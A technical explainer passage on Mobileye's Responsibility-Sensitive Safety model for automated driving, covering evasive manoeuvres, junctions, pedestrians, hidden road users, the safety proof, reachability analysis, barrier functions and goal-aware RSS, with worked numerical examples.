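Suppose a blue car is driving at 20 m/s in the right-hand lane. A red car is driving at the same speed in the left-hand lane, 15 metres ahead, with 1.5 metres of lateral distance between them. The limits are the same as in the earlier examples, with a response time of 0.5 seconds.

- **0 seconds:** The red car starts moving to the right, accelerating laterally at 0.2 m/s². The longitudinal distance is already unsafe, since 15 metres is well below 40.4, but the lateral distance is safe. The situation is not dangerous.
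- **2.5 seconds:** The red car reaches a lateral speed of 0.5 m/s and holds it. The lateral distance is down to 0.88 metres, still more than the required 0.63.
- **3 seconds:** The lateral distance falls below 0.63 metres. Both distances are now unsafe, so this is the danger threshold time. The lateral distance became unsafe last, which means that the cars must respond laterally. The blue car is driving straight and only has to continue doing so.
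- **3.5 seconds:** The response time ends with 0.38 metres left, and the red car must start braking laterally. If it does so at 0.8 m/s², it stops drifting at 4.1 seconds, with 0.22 metres to spare, and the situation is safe again.
- **After 3.5 seconds:** The red car keeps drifting at 0.5 m/s. It has now broken the rules.
- **4.25 seconds:** The lateral distance reaches zero, and part of the red car is directly in front of the blue one.

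The two cars have not crashed, because they are driving at the same speed. But if the red car now braked at 8 m/s², and the blue car kept its speed for half a second before braking at 4 m/s², the blue car would need a gap of 35 metres to avoid a crash, and it has only 15. If it braked at 8 m/s² after the same half second, it would stop with 5 metres to spare.

The blue car has broken no rule, and Mobileye also blames the car that cuts in at an unsafe distance. If the red car had changed lanes 50 metres ahead of the blue car, the longitudinal distance would have been safe throughout and the lane change would have been acceptable. If the red car had then slowed until the distance became too short, the blue car would have had to brake.

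Driver-assistance systems can cut in like this too. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) reports tests of such systems in live traffic. Some lane changes began at distances that are unsafe under a United Nations regulation. One assisted lane change was a hard cut-in of a kind uncommon even among human drivers.

The example also shows a gap in the basic proper response. Even when the red car is fully in the blue car's lane, the lateral distance is still the one that became unsafe last, so the basic response does not require the blue car to brake. The blue car could follow 15 metres behind indefinitely.

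### The duty to take evasive action

Definition 13 closes this gap and formalizes the fifth rule, that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. If the other car has not made its proper response and a legal evasive manoeuvre exists, the car must perform one while still obeying its own basic limits.

The car must first predict what the other car will do. Definition 11 uses a "naive prediction", in which the other car keeps its present acceleration. If it is braking, it continues until it stops and then stays there. The same applies to lateral movement. The prediction doesn't account for the driver's intentions, so a car drifting into a lane at 0.5 m/s is predicted to keep drifting and leave the lane on the other side.

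The car then plans its own longitudinal and lateral movement over a fixed period. Under Definition 12, the plan counts as an evasive manoeuvre if the two cars would not collide during that period and the situation would no longer be dangerous at its end. In the cut-in, gentle braking is enough. If the blue car brakes at 2 m/s² while the red car keeps its speed, then after just over two seconds the blue car is driving at 16 m/s and the gap is 19 metres, the safe distance at these speeds. Mobileye likewise expects a car in this position to brake, though only moderately, so that dangerous situations don't last long even when someone else caused them.

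A manoeuvre is legal if it meets two further conditions:

- When it begins, the car's accelerations must comply with its basic proper response to every other road user.
- Throughout the manoeuvre, the car must not brake harder than a_max,brake, accelerate harder than a_max,accel, or exceed a_lat,accel sideways.

These conditions are meant to prevent a second collision. Drivers behind have left only enough room for braking at up to a_max,brake, so harder braking could cause a rear-end crash. If a truck on the blue car's right is already at an unsafe distance both longitudinally and laterally, the blue car may have to stop moving towards it, so it cannot escape that way. When no legal manoeuvre exists, the car keeps to its basic response, even if the other car then hits it.

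"Legal" here means within the model's limits, not permitted by traffic law. Mobileye accepts that a car may have to break rules about lane lines or shoulders to avoid a crash. Weast adds that the fifth rule also applies when another driver exceeds the assumed limits, for instance by braking harder than expected.

Intel's suggested values would make a quick swerve impossible. With lateral acceleration limited to 0.2 m/s², moving 3.5 metres sideways takes more than eight seconds. At 2 m/s², it would take under three seconds. But raising the limit also increases the required gap between neighbouring cars, which makes it harder for them to drive side by side.

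A very short response time can reconcile the two. In *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) let cars swerve at up to 2 m/s² and assumed a worst-case lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² during the response time. With their response time of 0.1 seconds, two cars travelling straight need a lateral gap of only 0.22 metres. With a response time of one second, the same limits would require more than 12 metres.

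De Iaco and colleagues also went further than the fifth rule by treating a swerve as a normal response to a braking car whenever there is a free lane or shoulder. The distance needed to swerve grows more slowly with speed than braking distance does, so swerving allows shorter following distances at high speeds. The threshold is about 8 m/s if the follower's minimum braking rate is 2 m/s², and 14.6 m/s if it is 4 m/s². In their calculations, following distances fell by up to 42%. However, each car has to take account of two vehicles ahead, because the nearest one might swerve and reveal another that is braking. Their proof also assumes that cars never brake and swerve at the same time, and that a car that has committed to a lane change doesn't turn back.

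Intel's library does not make evasive manoeuvres. It lacks predictions of other vehicles' movements and a map of the free space around the car, so it cannot check whether a swerve would end in another collision or take the car off the road. It only restricts movement in the dangerous direction, and the driving policy can still brake harder or change lanes within those restrictions.

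## How do the rules handle junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users?

The distances defined so far assume that both cars follow the same lane or parallel lanes, an assumption that fails at a junction. When two routes cross at a right angle, the cars share no direction in which to measure a gap or decide which is in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore give each car's route its own coordinates and look at where the routes overlap.

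The lateral test changes little. Each car has a strip of its route that it could occupy if it accelerated sideways during the response time and then braked laterally. Under Definition 14, the lateral distance is safe if the two strips are at least μ apart. Where routes cross outright, the strips always overlap, so everything depends on the longitudinal distance. Definition 17 makes that distance safe if any of these conditions holds:

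1. The car without priority can stop before it enters the other route, even if it accelerates at a_max,accel during the response time and then brakes at only a_min,brake. If neither route has priority, both cars must be able to do this.
2. One car is in front, and the car behind can stop before reaching it, even if the front car brakes at a_max,brake. If both are still approaching the junction, the closer one counts as being in front. (An earlier version of the paper had this the wrong way round.)
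3. The cars cannot be at the same point at the same time. For every point where they might meet, one works out when each car could be there, assuming that it moves within the limits during the response time and then brakes. The two periods must not overlap.

With the limits from the earlier examples, a car approaching from a side road at 10 m/s needs 20.4 metres to stop. Until it is that close to the junction, the first condition holds and drivers on the main road need not react to it. At 5 m/s, the distance falls to 7.3 metres.

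Once the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response depends on which condition held last. If the first condition held last, the car with priority may drive normally and the other must brake. If it was the second, the car behind must brake. If it was the third, both must brake, along their routes and sideways. A car that cannot predict which way another will turn must check every route the other might take.

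### What a green light permits

In the model, a green light only gives a route priority over routes with a red light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the simple rule of blaming whichever driver had the red light. In their example, a car is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red, and a driver approaching on green is still expected to avoid hitting it.

The conditions above handle this case correctly. The stuck car is already on the other car's route, so it cannot stop before entering that route, and the first condition fails. But the stuck car is in front, so the second condition applies. At 20 m/s, the approaching car needs 65.4 metres to stop. Once the gap falls below that, it must start braking after its response time.

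Weast uses the harder case of a driver who runs a red light to show that a car could obey every traffic law and still have an avoidable crash, and concludes that the car with the green light should yield. Definition 18 alone does not always require this. If the car with the green light can still stop behind the red-light runner, the second condition protects both cars. But if the first condition was the last to hold, the car with priority "can drive normally". It then has to brake under a separate duty to take evasive action when another driver has failed to respond properly.

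The rules for junctions also have to let a car without priority go at some point. *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2024) develops a version of RSS in which such a car may cross if, by accelerating, it can clear the area where the routes overlap at least half a second before the other vehicle could arrive. This must hold even if the other vehicle is speeding, for instance at 110% of the limit. The car may also enter if the other vehicle would need only gentle braking to stop.

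Wang chose the half second by examining 4,057 recorded crossings. In 81.4% of them the driver left more than half a second, and in 61.6% more than a second, so a one-second rule would have forbidden more than a third of these crossings. Wang also considers a car ahead that might stop just beyond the junction. The car behind then has to wait, because it cannot count on clearing the junction, however hard it could accelerate on an empty road.

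### Roads without lanes

The roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris has no clear lanes, but each car still follows a recognisable route, so the definitions for junctions apply. A car park may not have routes. For such places, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare whole trajectories, meaning a car's position at every future moment, instead of separating longitudinal from lateral movement.

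Each car has two sets of possible trajectories, one containing every path it could take if it braked within the limits and the other every path it could take if it carried on driving normally. Two trajectories do not collide if the cars stay more than a small distance apart until both have stopped, or until one has stopped and the other is heading away from it.

Under Definition 22, two cars are at a safe distance if no braking trajectory of one collides with any braking trajectory of the other. They are also at a safe distance if only one of the cars can prevent a collision by braking while the other drives on. For example, when one car follows another across a car park, the rear car can prevent a collision by braking, whatever the front car does. If only the front car brakes, the rear car may hit it. When the distance becomes too short, the rear car therefore must brake and the front car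 may continue. In the remaining cases both must brake, and once both have stopped, either may drive away from the other.

Without a lane, it is less clear what braking in a straight line means. A car at a steady speed and steering angle moves roughly in a circle, whose radius is its speed divided by the rate at which its heading changes. At 3 m/s and 0.3 radians per second, for example, the radius is 10 metres. The model allows the circle to change by a limited amount during the response time. After that, the car must stay on the same circle while braking.

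The car brakes along a circle instead of steering away from the other car, because steering away could take it towards a third car. This makes the rule cautious, since the calculation includes every circle the car might end up on, and these spread apart quickly.

### Pedestrians

The same ideas apply to pedestrians, with different limits. On a zebra crossing or a pavement beside a fast road, a pedestrian has a clearly defined route. In a residential street, the model treats a pedestrian like a car in a car park, but without the circular paths. It assumes that pedestrians can change direction only by a limited amount during the response time, then continue in a straight line until they stop.

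Priority between cars and pedestrians depends on the place and, at a crossing with lights, on the signal. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, while on roads with a pavement drivers may assume that nobody will suddenly run out. A car with a green light may approach a crossing at normal speed while someone waits at the kerb, but it must brake if that person steps out while it is still at a safe distance.

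Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work through the case of a person standing in a residential street. They assume a response time of half a second and a limit of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and slowing down. A standing person could set off in any direction:

- During the response time, the person covers ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres and reaches 1 m/s.
- Stopping from 1 m/s takes 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres.

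These add up to 50 centimetres, so a car must always be able to stop before it comes within that distance of the person. At 10 m/s, it would have to start responding about 21 metres away.

Their other calculation, for a person running at 10 km/h, appears to contain a mistake. They round this speed to 2.7 m/s, keep the other values, and conclude that the person needs "roughly 15m" to stop. The same two steps give about 5 metres. The runner covers 2.7 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.6 metres during the response time, reaching 3.7 m/s, and then needs 3.7²/4, or about 3.4 metres, to stop.

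Both an earlier version of the paper and the later one give 15 metres without explanation. The cause may be a missed division by 4, which would give 15.3 metres, but this is a guess. The runner would need 15 metres to stop only if they slowed down at about 0.5 m/s². The error does not affect the definitions, but it makes cars more cautious, because they are not allowed to enter the runner's path within the stated distance.

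The limit of 2 m/s² is open to question. Wang assumes that a pedestrian near a zebra crossing can instantly reach a top speed of 5.02 m/s, which 99% of the pedestrians in a set of traffic recordings did not exceed. A person standing 2 metres from a car's path would need 1.4 seconds to reach it under the founding paper's assumptions, but only 0.4 seconds under Wang's.

### Why a car cannot assume the worst about what it cannot see

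All these rules apply to road users that the car has detected. Buildings, parked cars and other traffic hide others, so a car may be in a dangerous situation without detecting the danger. An object's exposure time is the first moment when nothing blocks the view of it (Definition 23). The ordinary rules apply from then on, but it may already be too late to respond.

Under the most careful policy, a car would assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that such a car could never leave a side street with a building at the corner. Suppose it needs four seconds to cross the main road. A hidden car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in that time, and one at 100 km/h covers 111 metres. However far the view extends, a car beyond it could arrive before the crossing is finished if it were moving fast enough.

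Definition 24 therefore sets upper and lower limits on the speeds that a car must expect from hidden road users, along and across their routes. The limits depend on the place and on who has priority. The car at the corner can then creep forward until it sees far enough, as a human driver would. The limits also apply to the car itself, which may be hidden from others and so must not drive faster than they can reasonably expect.

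Limits on sideways speed matter when a car passes a parked bus. Another car, hidden in front of the bus, might have begun pulling out at a technically safe distance. Common sense would not excuse its driver for pulling out without making sure of being seen. The passing car may therefore assume that hidden vehicles move sideways only slowly, so it does not have to slow down very much.

### The stopped car behind a swerving car

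Traffic ahead can also hide hazards. Suppose a yellow car is following a red one at a safe distance on a motorway when the red car swerves and reveals a stationary blue car. The fifth rule requires the yellow car to swerve too if it can, but it may be unable to avoid a crash if the next lane is occupied.

It could only rule this out by always leaving enough room to stop for a stationary object just ahead of the red car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car driving at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² would need a gap of 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, and note that drivers often leave much less. Their figure excludes response time and assumes very strong brakes. With the limits from the earlier examples, the gap would be 135 metres, compared with 79 metres for ordinary following at that speed.

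Definition 25 lets the yellow car rely on the red driver instead. If the red car had kept a safe distance from the blue one, it could have braked to a stop, and the yellow car could have stopped behind it. This situation can arise only if someone has broken the rules, so the yellow car doesn't have to prepare for it. If it happens anyway, the yellow car must respond as soon as it sees the blue car.

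Wang applies similar reasoning to what a driver can see ahead of the leading car. Drivers rarely brake hard for no reason, so if there is plenty of room in front of the leader, the follower may assume a lower maximum braking rate for it, as low as half the usual limit. Wang tested this on 12,380 lane changes recorded on German motorways. With maximum braking rates of 10 m/s² for the leader and 8 m/s² for the follower, the relaxed assumption raised the share of lane changes that counted as safe from 76.1% to 92.1%. This brings the rules closer to human habits, but the assumption would fail if the leader braked hard for some other reason, such as debris on the road.

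### Children between parked cars

Definition 26 combines these exceptions into one rule. A car must respond properly to everyone it can see. It must also respond to anyone who might be hidden, moving at any possible speed, unless the model counts that situation as unreasonable. The speed at which a car may pass a row of parked vehicles therefore depends on what it may assume about a child who might be behind them.

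The literature on RSS is unclear about how much a car should slow down for pedestrians it cannot see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a car "can assume that the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in", which suggests that it need hardly slow down. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, found the published explanations seemingly contradictory. Some RSS texts describe slowing down for a person who might be behind any obstacle as too defensive. Yet under a rule in one of those texts, a car avoids responsibility for a collision only if its average speed, from when the pedestrian came into view until the collision, was lower than the pedestrian's. To meet that condition, a car might have to drive at less than 10 km/h wherever someone could be hidden.

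A car's safe speed depends heavily on how fast a pedestrian is assumed to move. Suppose a child steps out 2 metres from the path of a car that responds after half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the child walks at 5 km/h, the car has 1.44 seconds to stop, which it can do from up to 27 km/h. If the child runs at 10 km/h, the car has 0.72 seconds and can stop only from up to about 6 km/h.

Official tests use the lower speed, 5 km/h. In one scenario from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, a dummy child emerges from behind a large parked vehicle at that speed, and European Union rules for approving automated vehicles use the same speed for pedestrians. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast, and that the tests check whether a car reacts promptly but don't specify how much it should slow down beforehand. The EU rules also require a car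 to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area, which Graubohm and colleagues consider physically impossible in some cases.

Graubohm and colleagues also developed their own formula for a speed from which the car can stop if anyone emerges from a gap large enough to hide a person. In simulation, it led to much lower speeds, even without worst-case assumptions. Human drivers do not usually slow down that much, and accept a small risk each time. A manufacturer has to choose between driving slower and accepting that risk once for a whole fleet, and Graubohm and colleagues argue that this choice needs a broad public debate.

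### Narrowing down what might be hidden

Later work tries to avoid needless caution by making better use of what the car has already seen. If a driver has watched a gap between two buildings for several seconds and no car has come out, there cannot be a fast car just behind the corner. Wang turned this into an algorithm that divides a hidden stretch of road into small cells, each representing a range of positions and speeds a vehicle there might have. At every step, the algorithm spreads the cells out as far as such vehicles could have travelled and deletes those that have come into view. The remaining cells cover every possibility within the assumed limits, so the safety argument still holds. The method helps less when the hidden stretch leads to more road the car cannot see, because new vehicles may enter that stretch at any time.

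In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) measured how much such a memory helps. They took eight scenes from Waymo's public driving data, sampled vehicles and pedestrians that might have been hidden in each, and discarded those that could not have stayed out of sight in earlier frames. Going back 20 frames instead of one reduced the number of possible vehicles by 18% and of possible pedestrians by 22%, which is useful but modest. In six of the scenes, they also found a path by which a hidden vehicle could hit the car if the car kept to its plan, though the car could avoid the collision by responding. Because the method tests only a sample of possibilities, it cannot prove that a hidden area is empty.

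Another approach limits the probability of a collision instead of guarding against the worst case. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, simulated a car passing a parked truck while pedestrians stepped out from behind it at random times. Their controller first estimates the chance of getting past safely from each position and speed. When that chance falls below a chosen level, the controller restricts the car's acceleration to raise it again. They compared this with a cautious controller that brakes whenever the estimated risk is above zero, using 50 runs for each starting position.

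| Start | Probability limit | Braking at any risk |
|---|---|---|
| 180 m away at 2 m/s | 26.9 s, 98% safe | 55.5 s, 100% safe |
| 120 m away at 6 m/s | 23.5 s, 98% safe | 31.4 s, 98% safe |
| 60 m away at 2 m/s | 11.2 s, 100% safe | 22.6 s, 98% safe |

The car with the probability limit was up to twice as fast, with about the same number of collisions. But these tests allowed a 5% or 10% chance of a collision, far more than anyone would accept on a real road, and a 98% safety rate means that one run in 50 ended in a crash. Fifty runs are also too few to measure risks of one in a million. A third controller, which planned for the worst case of a hidden pedestrian moving at the fastest assumed speed, was still safe in only 82% to 94% of runs. Wang and colleagues attribute some of its collisions to an inaccurate model of how the car moves. RSS depends on such a model too, since a car that brakes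 less hard than a_min,brake can crash even at a safe distance.

Roadside sensors could remove some blind spots. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) reports that in one simulated scenario based on Euro NCAP, all the roadside units together prevented up to about 95% of accidents. In two scenarios with turning cars, though, most single units prevented between 0% and 25%, compared with 33% for the car's own sensors. The roadside cameras faced the incoming roads and the middle of the junction, so the car approached largely through their blind spot.

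Automated vehicles can also block other road users' view. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) used virtual reality to study people crossing several lanes in front of automated trucks. The results suggest that a truck can make it harder for a pedestrian to judge other approaching vehicles. A car in the next lane may fail to yield even when the truck yields correctly. Definition 24 requires a vehicle to drive so that others can cope with not seeing it, but does not require it to do the same for traffic that it hides from them.

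## In what sense do the rules define a safe set?

The rules divide the possible states of the road into three regions. For one car following another, a state consists of the gap and the two speeds. The state is in the collision region if the gap is zero, in the dangerous region if the gap is above zero but smaller than the safe distance d_min, and in the non-dangerous region if the gap is at least d_min. On a road with several lanes, a state is dangerous only if the lateral distance is also too short.

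Two cars in the non-dangerous region must pass through the dangerous region before they can collide, so a proof of safety only has to cover the time they spend there.

A car in a situation the rules call "dangerous" may still be able to avoid a crash. With the limits from the earlier worked example, any gap below 40.4 metres is dangerous when both cars are driving at 20 m/s. But if the front car braked at 8 m/s², a rear car that braked without delay could avoid a collision from 25 metres by braking at 4 m/s², or from any gap by braking at 8 m/s². The rules define a safe set that is smaller than the largest possible one because they allow for slow responses and gentle braking.

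### The inductive proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first prove that a car on a single-lane road never hits the car in front if it responds properly and the front car does not reverse or brake harder than a_max,brake. The proof splits the drive into intervals, each ending when the situation is not dangerous, and shows that no collision can happen in any of them.

1. The first interval ends when the rear car sets off. It has hit nobody from behind, because it has not moved. The situation is not dangerous, because the rules forbid a stationary car to set off in a dangerous one.
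2. Now suppose that the cars have reached the end of some interval safely. If the situation never becomes dangerous again, there can be no collision, and the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise, the situation becomes dangerous at some later moment. Just before that, the gap was safe, so by the definition of a safe distance the rear car can respond properly and stop without a collision.
4. The response continues until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If the gap is safe, the next interval begins there. If the car has stopped, it must wait until the situation is no longer dangerous, and the next interval begins when it sets off.

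The proof does not depend on how the car drives while the situation is not dangerous, so the car could then accelerate hard or follow the instructions of a neural network.

The argument doesn't cover a car that crosses the edge of the dangerous region infinitely often within a few seconds, because the intervals would become shorter and shorter and never get past a certain moment. No real car does this, since its computer makes a limited number of decisions per second.

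### From one pair of cars to a whole road

Lemma 5 of the paper extends the result to roads with several lanes. If all lanes share the same geometry and every car always makes its basic proper response, there will be no collisions. This is the "utopia" that the paper was meant to prove possible.

The proof considers each pair of cars separately and uses the same kind of intervals. If both cars respond properly once a situation becomes dangerous, either the situation stops being dangerous or the cars stop approaching each other, along the road or sideways. In the latter case, they may remain too close for a while, but they cannot collide unless they start approaching each other again. Adding the duty to take evasive action does not affect the proof, because a legal evasive manoeuvre must comply with the basic response.

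Lemma 5 requires every car to cooperate, because a car driving straight ahead cannot stop its neighbour from drifting into it. The single-lane result requires only a careful rear car and a front car that stays within its limits.

Checking cars in pairs is enough because each safe distance already covers everything that the other car may do, whatever its reason. Suppose the first car in a queue brakes hard and the second brakes in response. The third car has left room for the second to brake at up to a_max,brake, so it does not need to account for the first. This "star-shape" calculation puts one's own car in the middle, with a line to each of the others. Ten neighbours require ten checks. A planner that had to consider all ten together, each able to brake, drive on or change lanes, would face 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

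Pairwise checks are useful only if the car can obey all the resulting limits at once. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest of these limits satisfies the rest. A car behind sets a lower limit, because the car must not brake harder than a_max,brake. The upper and lower limits are compatible as long as a_min,brake is below a_max,brake. A car with neighbours on both sides can obey the limits from both by driving straight.

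Limits from different cars can still conflict where the lanes do not share the same geometry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car at a place where two routes diverge. To respond properly to another car on either route, it must stay in the middle of that route, so it cannot respond properly to cars on both routes at once. This is one reason junctions have their own definitions.

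### The set that a car never leaves

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it and follows the prescribed control never leaves it. The non-dangerous region is not forward invariant. The rules let a car keep accelerating for the whole response time after the situation has become dangerous, so a car can obey every rule and still enter the dangerous region.

What a car never leaves is a larger set that also takes account of how much response time it has left. Call this τ. It equals ρ while the situation is not dangerous, counts down to zero once it is, and resets when the gap is safe again. The gap that the car needs is the usual formula with τ in place of ρ:

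D(τ) = v_r·τ + ½·a_max,accel·τ² + (v_r + τ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake)

The table shows the worst case for two cars that start at 20 m/s, exactly 40.375 metres apart. The front car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², while the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Time | Rear speed | Front speed | Gap | D(τ) | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
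| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 40.38 m | 40.38 m | 40.38 m |
| 0.25 s | 20.5 m/s | 18 m/s | 40.06 m | 40.06 m | 48.03 m |
| 0.5 s | 21 m/s | 16 m/s | 39.13 m | 39.13 m | 55.25 m |
| 2.5 s | 13 m/s | 0 m/s | 21.13 m | 21.13 m | 31.25 m |
| 5.75 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m | 0.38 m |

After a quarter of a second, the gap is eight metres shorter than the full formula requires. That formula allows another half second to respond, but the car has already used half of that time. If the formula uses the remaining 0.25 seconds instead, the required gap equals the actual gap, and the same is true in all the other rows.

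A short calculation shows that this always works. Let a be the rear car's actual acceleration and b the front car's actual braking. During the response time, D(τ) changes at the rate

−v_r − (a_max,accel − a)·(τ + (v_r + τ·a_max,accel) / a_min,brake) + v_f·b / a_max,brake

Since a is at most a_max,accel and b is at most a_max,brake, the rate of change of D(τ) is never more than v_f − v_r, the rate at which the gap changes. The margin between the gap and D(τ) therefore cannot shrink. It stays constant in the worst case and grows with any milder behaviour. The same holds after the response time, provided that the rear car brakes at a_min,brake or more. If D(τ) is negative, the front car must be faster (again assuming that a_min,brake is no greater than a_max,brake), so the gap is growing anyway. The calculation applies at every moment, so it also settles the point left open in the induction.

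Hasuo reaches the same conclusion using logic. Under this definition, a car complies with the rules if, at every moment, either a safety condition holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that began when that response's condition held. A car that complies never collides. The second half of the definition matters because positions and speeds at a single moment do not show when a response began.

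With several lanes, the state must also record whether the longitudinal or lateral distance became unsafe last. Suppose one car is 15 metres behind another at 20 m/s. If the rear car gradually closed the gap, it must brake. If the front car cut in, the rear car's basic response does not require braking, even though the positions and speeds are the same in both cases. The safe set therefore consists of situations together with some of their history.

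### Reachability analysis and barrier functions

Engineers had other ways to define safe sets long before RSS. One is reachability analysis, which computes every state that other road users could reach within some period, so that the car can avoid those states. When one car follows another, RSS and reachability analysis give the same minimum distance if they use the same limits, because d_min is the solution to that reachability problem written as a formula.

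How cautious a safety analysis is depends mostly on its assumptions about other drivers, and much less on its method. Suppose an analysis allows every motion that is physically possible, and a car can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction. After one second, the car could be anywhere within 4 metres of the point it would have reached at a steady velocity, and after two seconds anywhere within 16 metres. Lanes are only 3 or 4 metres wide, so a car that had to stay out of its neighbours' reach could hardly drive in traffic. RSS with Intel's suggested limits assumes that a neighbour driving straight will accelerate sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s² before responding, which would move it at most 0.4 metres in two seconds. A reachability analysis that made the same assumption would give a similarly relaxed answer.

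Reachability analysis can handle vehicles and obstacles for which nobody has derived a formula, but it takes far more computation. A simple version divides each variable into steps and checks every combination. For two cars in one lane, the gap and the two speeds give a million combinations at 100 steps each. Adding the sideways gap and the two sideways speeds raises that to a trillion. Faster methods approximate the set of reachable states. Overestimating the set is safe but makes the car more cautious.

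Such methods can be fast enough to use while driving. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a safeguard for a model race car that switches to a safety controller when the analysis labels an action unsafe. In simulation, the safeguard eliminated all collisions for a car with a simple path-following controller.

A control barrier function works differently. It assigns each state a margin h, which is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the general theory. The controller must choose an action u for which

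(rate of change of h under u) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The margin may shrink, but only at a limited rate, and once it has reached zero it may not shrink any further. The set is therefore forward invariant under any controller that satisfies the inequality, provided that a suitable action always exists.

For two cars in one lane, h can be the gap minus the safe distance. Suppose for simplicity that the response time is zero, the other limits are as before, and α(h) = k·h for some constant k. If the front car may brake at a_max,brake at any moment, the rear car's acceleration must be no more than

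a_min,brake·(k·h / v_r − 1)

At 20 m/s, the safe distance without a response time is 25 metres. With k = 0.5 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Gap | Margin h | Barrier function | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 m | 60 m | May accelerate at up to 2 m/s² | No limit |
| 65 m | 40 m | May keep its speed | No limit |
| 45 m | 20 m | Must brake at 2 m/s² | No limit |
| 25 m | 0 m | Must brake at 4 m/s² | Must brake at 4 m/s² |

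The barrier function makes the car slow down early and gradually, whereas RSS does not restrict it until the margin is gone and then requires full braking. The barrier function gives a more comfortable ride but keeps the cars further apart. Raising k makes it behave more like RSS. With k = 2 per second, the car may keep its speed until the gap is 35 metres.

A barrier function takes little computation to use, since the controller only has to check an inequality at each step. Finding a valid one is harder, because the car's brakes must be strong enough to satisfy the inequality everywhere on the edge of the set. For cars in one lane, RSS in effect provides a barrier function, which is the gap minus D(τ), with the remaining response time as an extra variable.

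The general definition does not mention other drivers, so engineers have to build those drivers' behaviour into the equations. If they assumed in the example that the front car would keep its speed, the rear car could drive at a steady 20 m/s with a margin of zero. The guarantee would then fail as soon as the front car braked. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) and *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) both study how responsibility is divided between agents, and both use barrier functions. RSS fixes that division in advance through its rules about who must brake.

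### Deriving rules for new situations

RSS formulas are quick to compute, but RSS needs many of them. Each rule pairs a condition with a response, and someone has to prove that the response is safe from every state where the condition holds. The rule for following another car does not cover turning across oncoming traffic. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu et al., 2023) mentions a report that the autopilot of the CARLA driving simulator behaved dangerously at a junction even with the RSS library as a safeguard. The paper explains that the library was essentially applying the rule for following.

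Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, developed a systematic way to derive new rules. It builds on Hoare logic, which computer scientists use to prove that programs are correct. A statement in Hoare logic has the form {P} program {Q}, meaning that if P is true before the program runs, Q will be true afterwards. Hasuo and colleagues extended it to programs that contain differential equations, so that a "program" can describe a car braking or cruising. They also added a condition S that must be true the whole time:

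{A} α {B} : S

This fits RSS closely. A is the condition, α is the proper response, and S requires that there be no collision. B adds a goal, such as having stopped in a particular place; the original rules have none. The statement also requires the manoeuvre to finish, so a car that stays safe by waiting forever does not satisfy it. The extended version is called goal-aware RSS.

The logic lets one build long manoeuvres from short ones. If {A} α {B} and {B} β {C} are true, then doing α followed by β leads from A to C. In practice, one works backwards from the goal, asking at each step what must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed.

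### Pulling over onto the shoulder

The main example is a car in lane 1 that has to make an emergency stop at a given point on the shoulder, which is lane 3. Two other cars are driving in lane 2, and a third is ahead in lane 1. If the car only keeps its distance from whatever is in front of it, it may never get out of lane 1.

Hasuo and colleagues split the task into four parts: getting into position to merge, changing to lane 2, changing to lane 3, and stopping at the target. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) sets out the formulas. For the last part, the car must have at least v²/(2·a_min,brake) of road left. Its response is to cruise for as long as it can and then brake to a stop at the target. If v is 20 m/s and a_min,brake is 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres. If it has 150 metres,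 it cruises for five seconds and brakes for another five.

A simplified calculation shows how the conditions build up. Suppose all the cars drive at 20 m/s, each lane change takes four seconds at a steady speed, and the car starts level with the rear car in lane 2. The formulas in this example leave out the response time, so the safe distance is 25 metres.

- **Stopping** takes 50 metres.
- **Changing to lane 3** takes 80 metres, so the car must start with at least 130 metres left.
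- **Changing to lane 2** takes another 80 metres, so it must start with at least 210.
- **Merging in front of the rear car** means first getting 25 metres ahead of it. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² until it is back at 20 m/s, this takes about 147 metres. It needs 357 metres in all.
- **Merging behind that car** means first dropping back 25 metres. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² and then accelerates at 2 m/s², this takes about 97 metres. It needs 307 metres in all.

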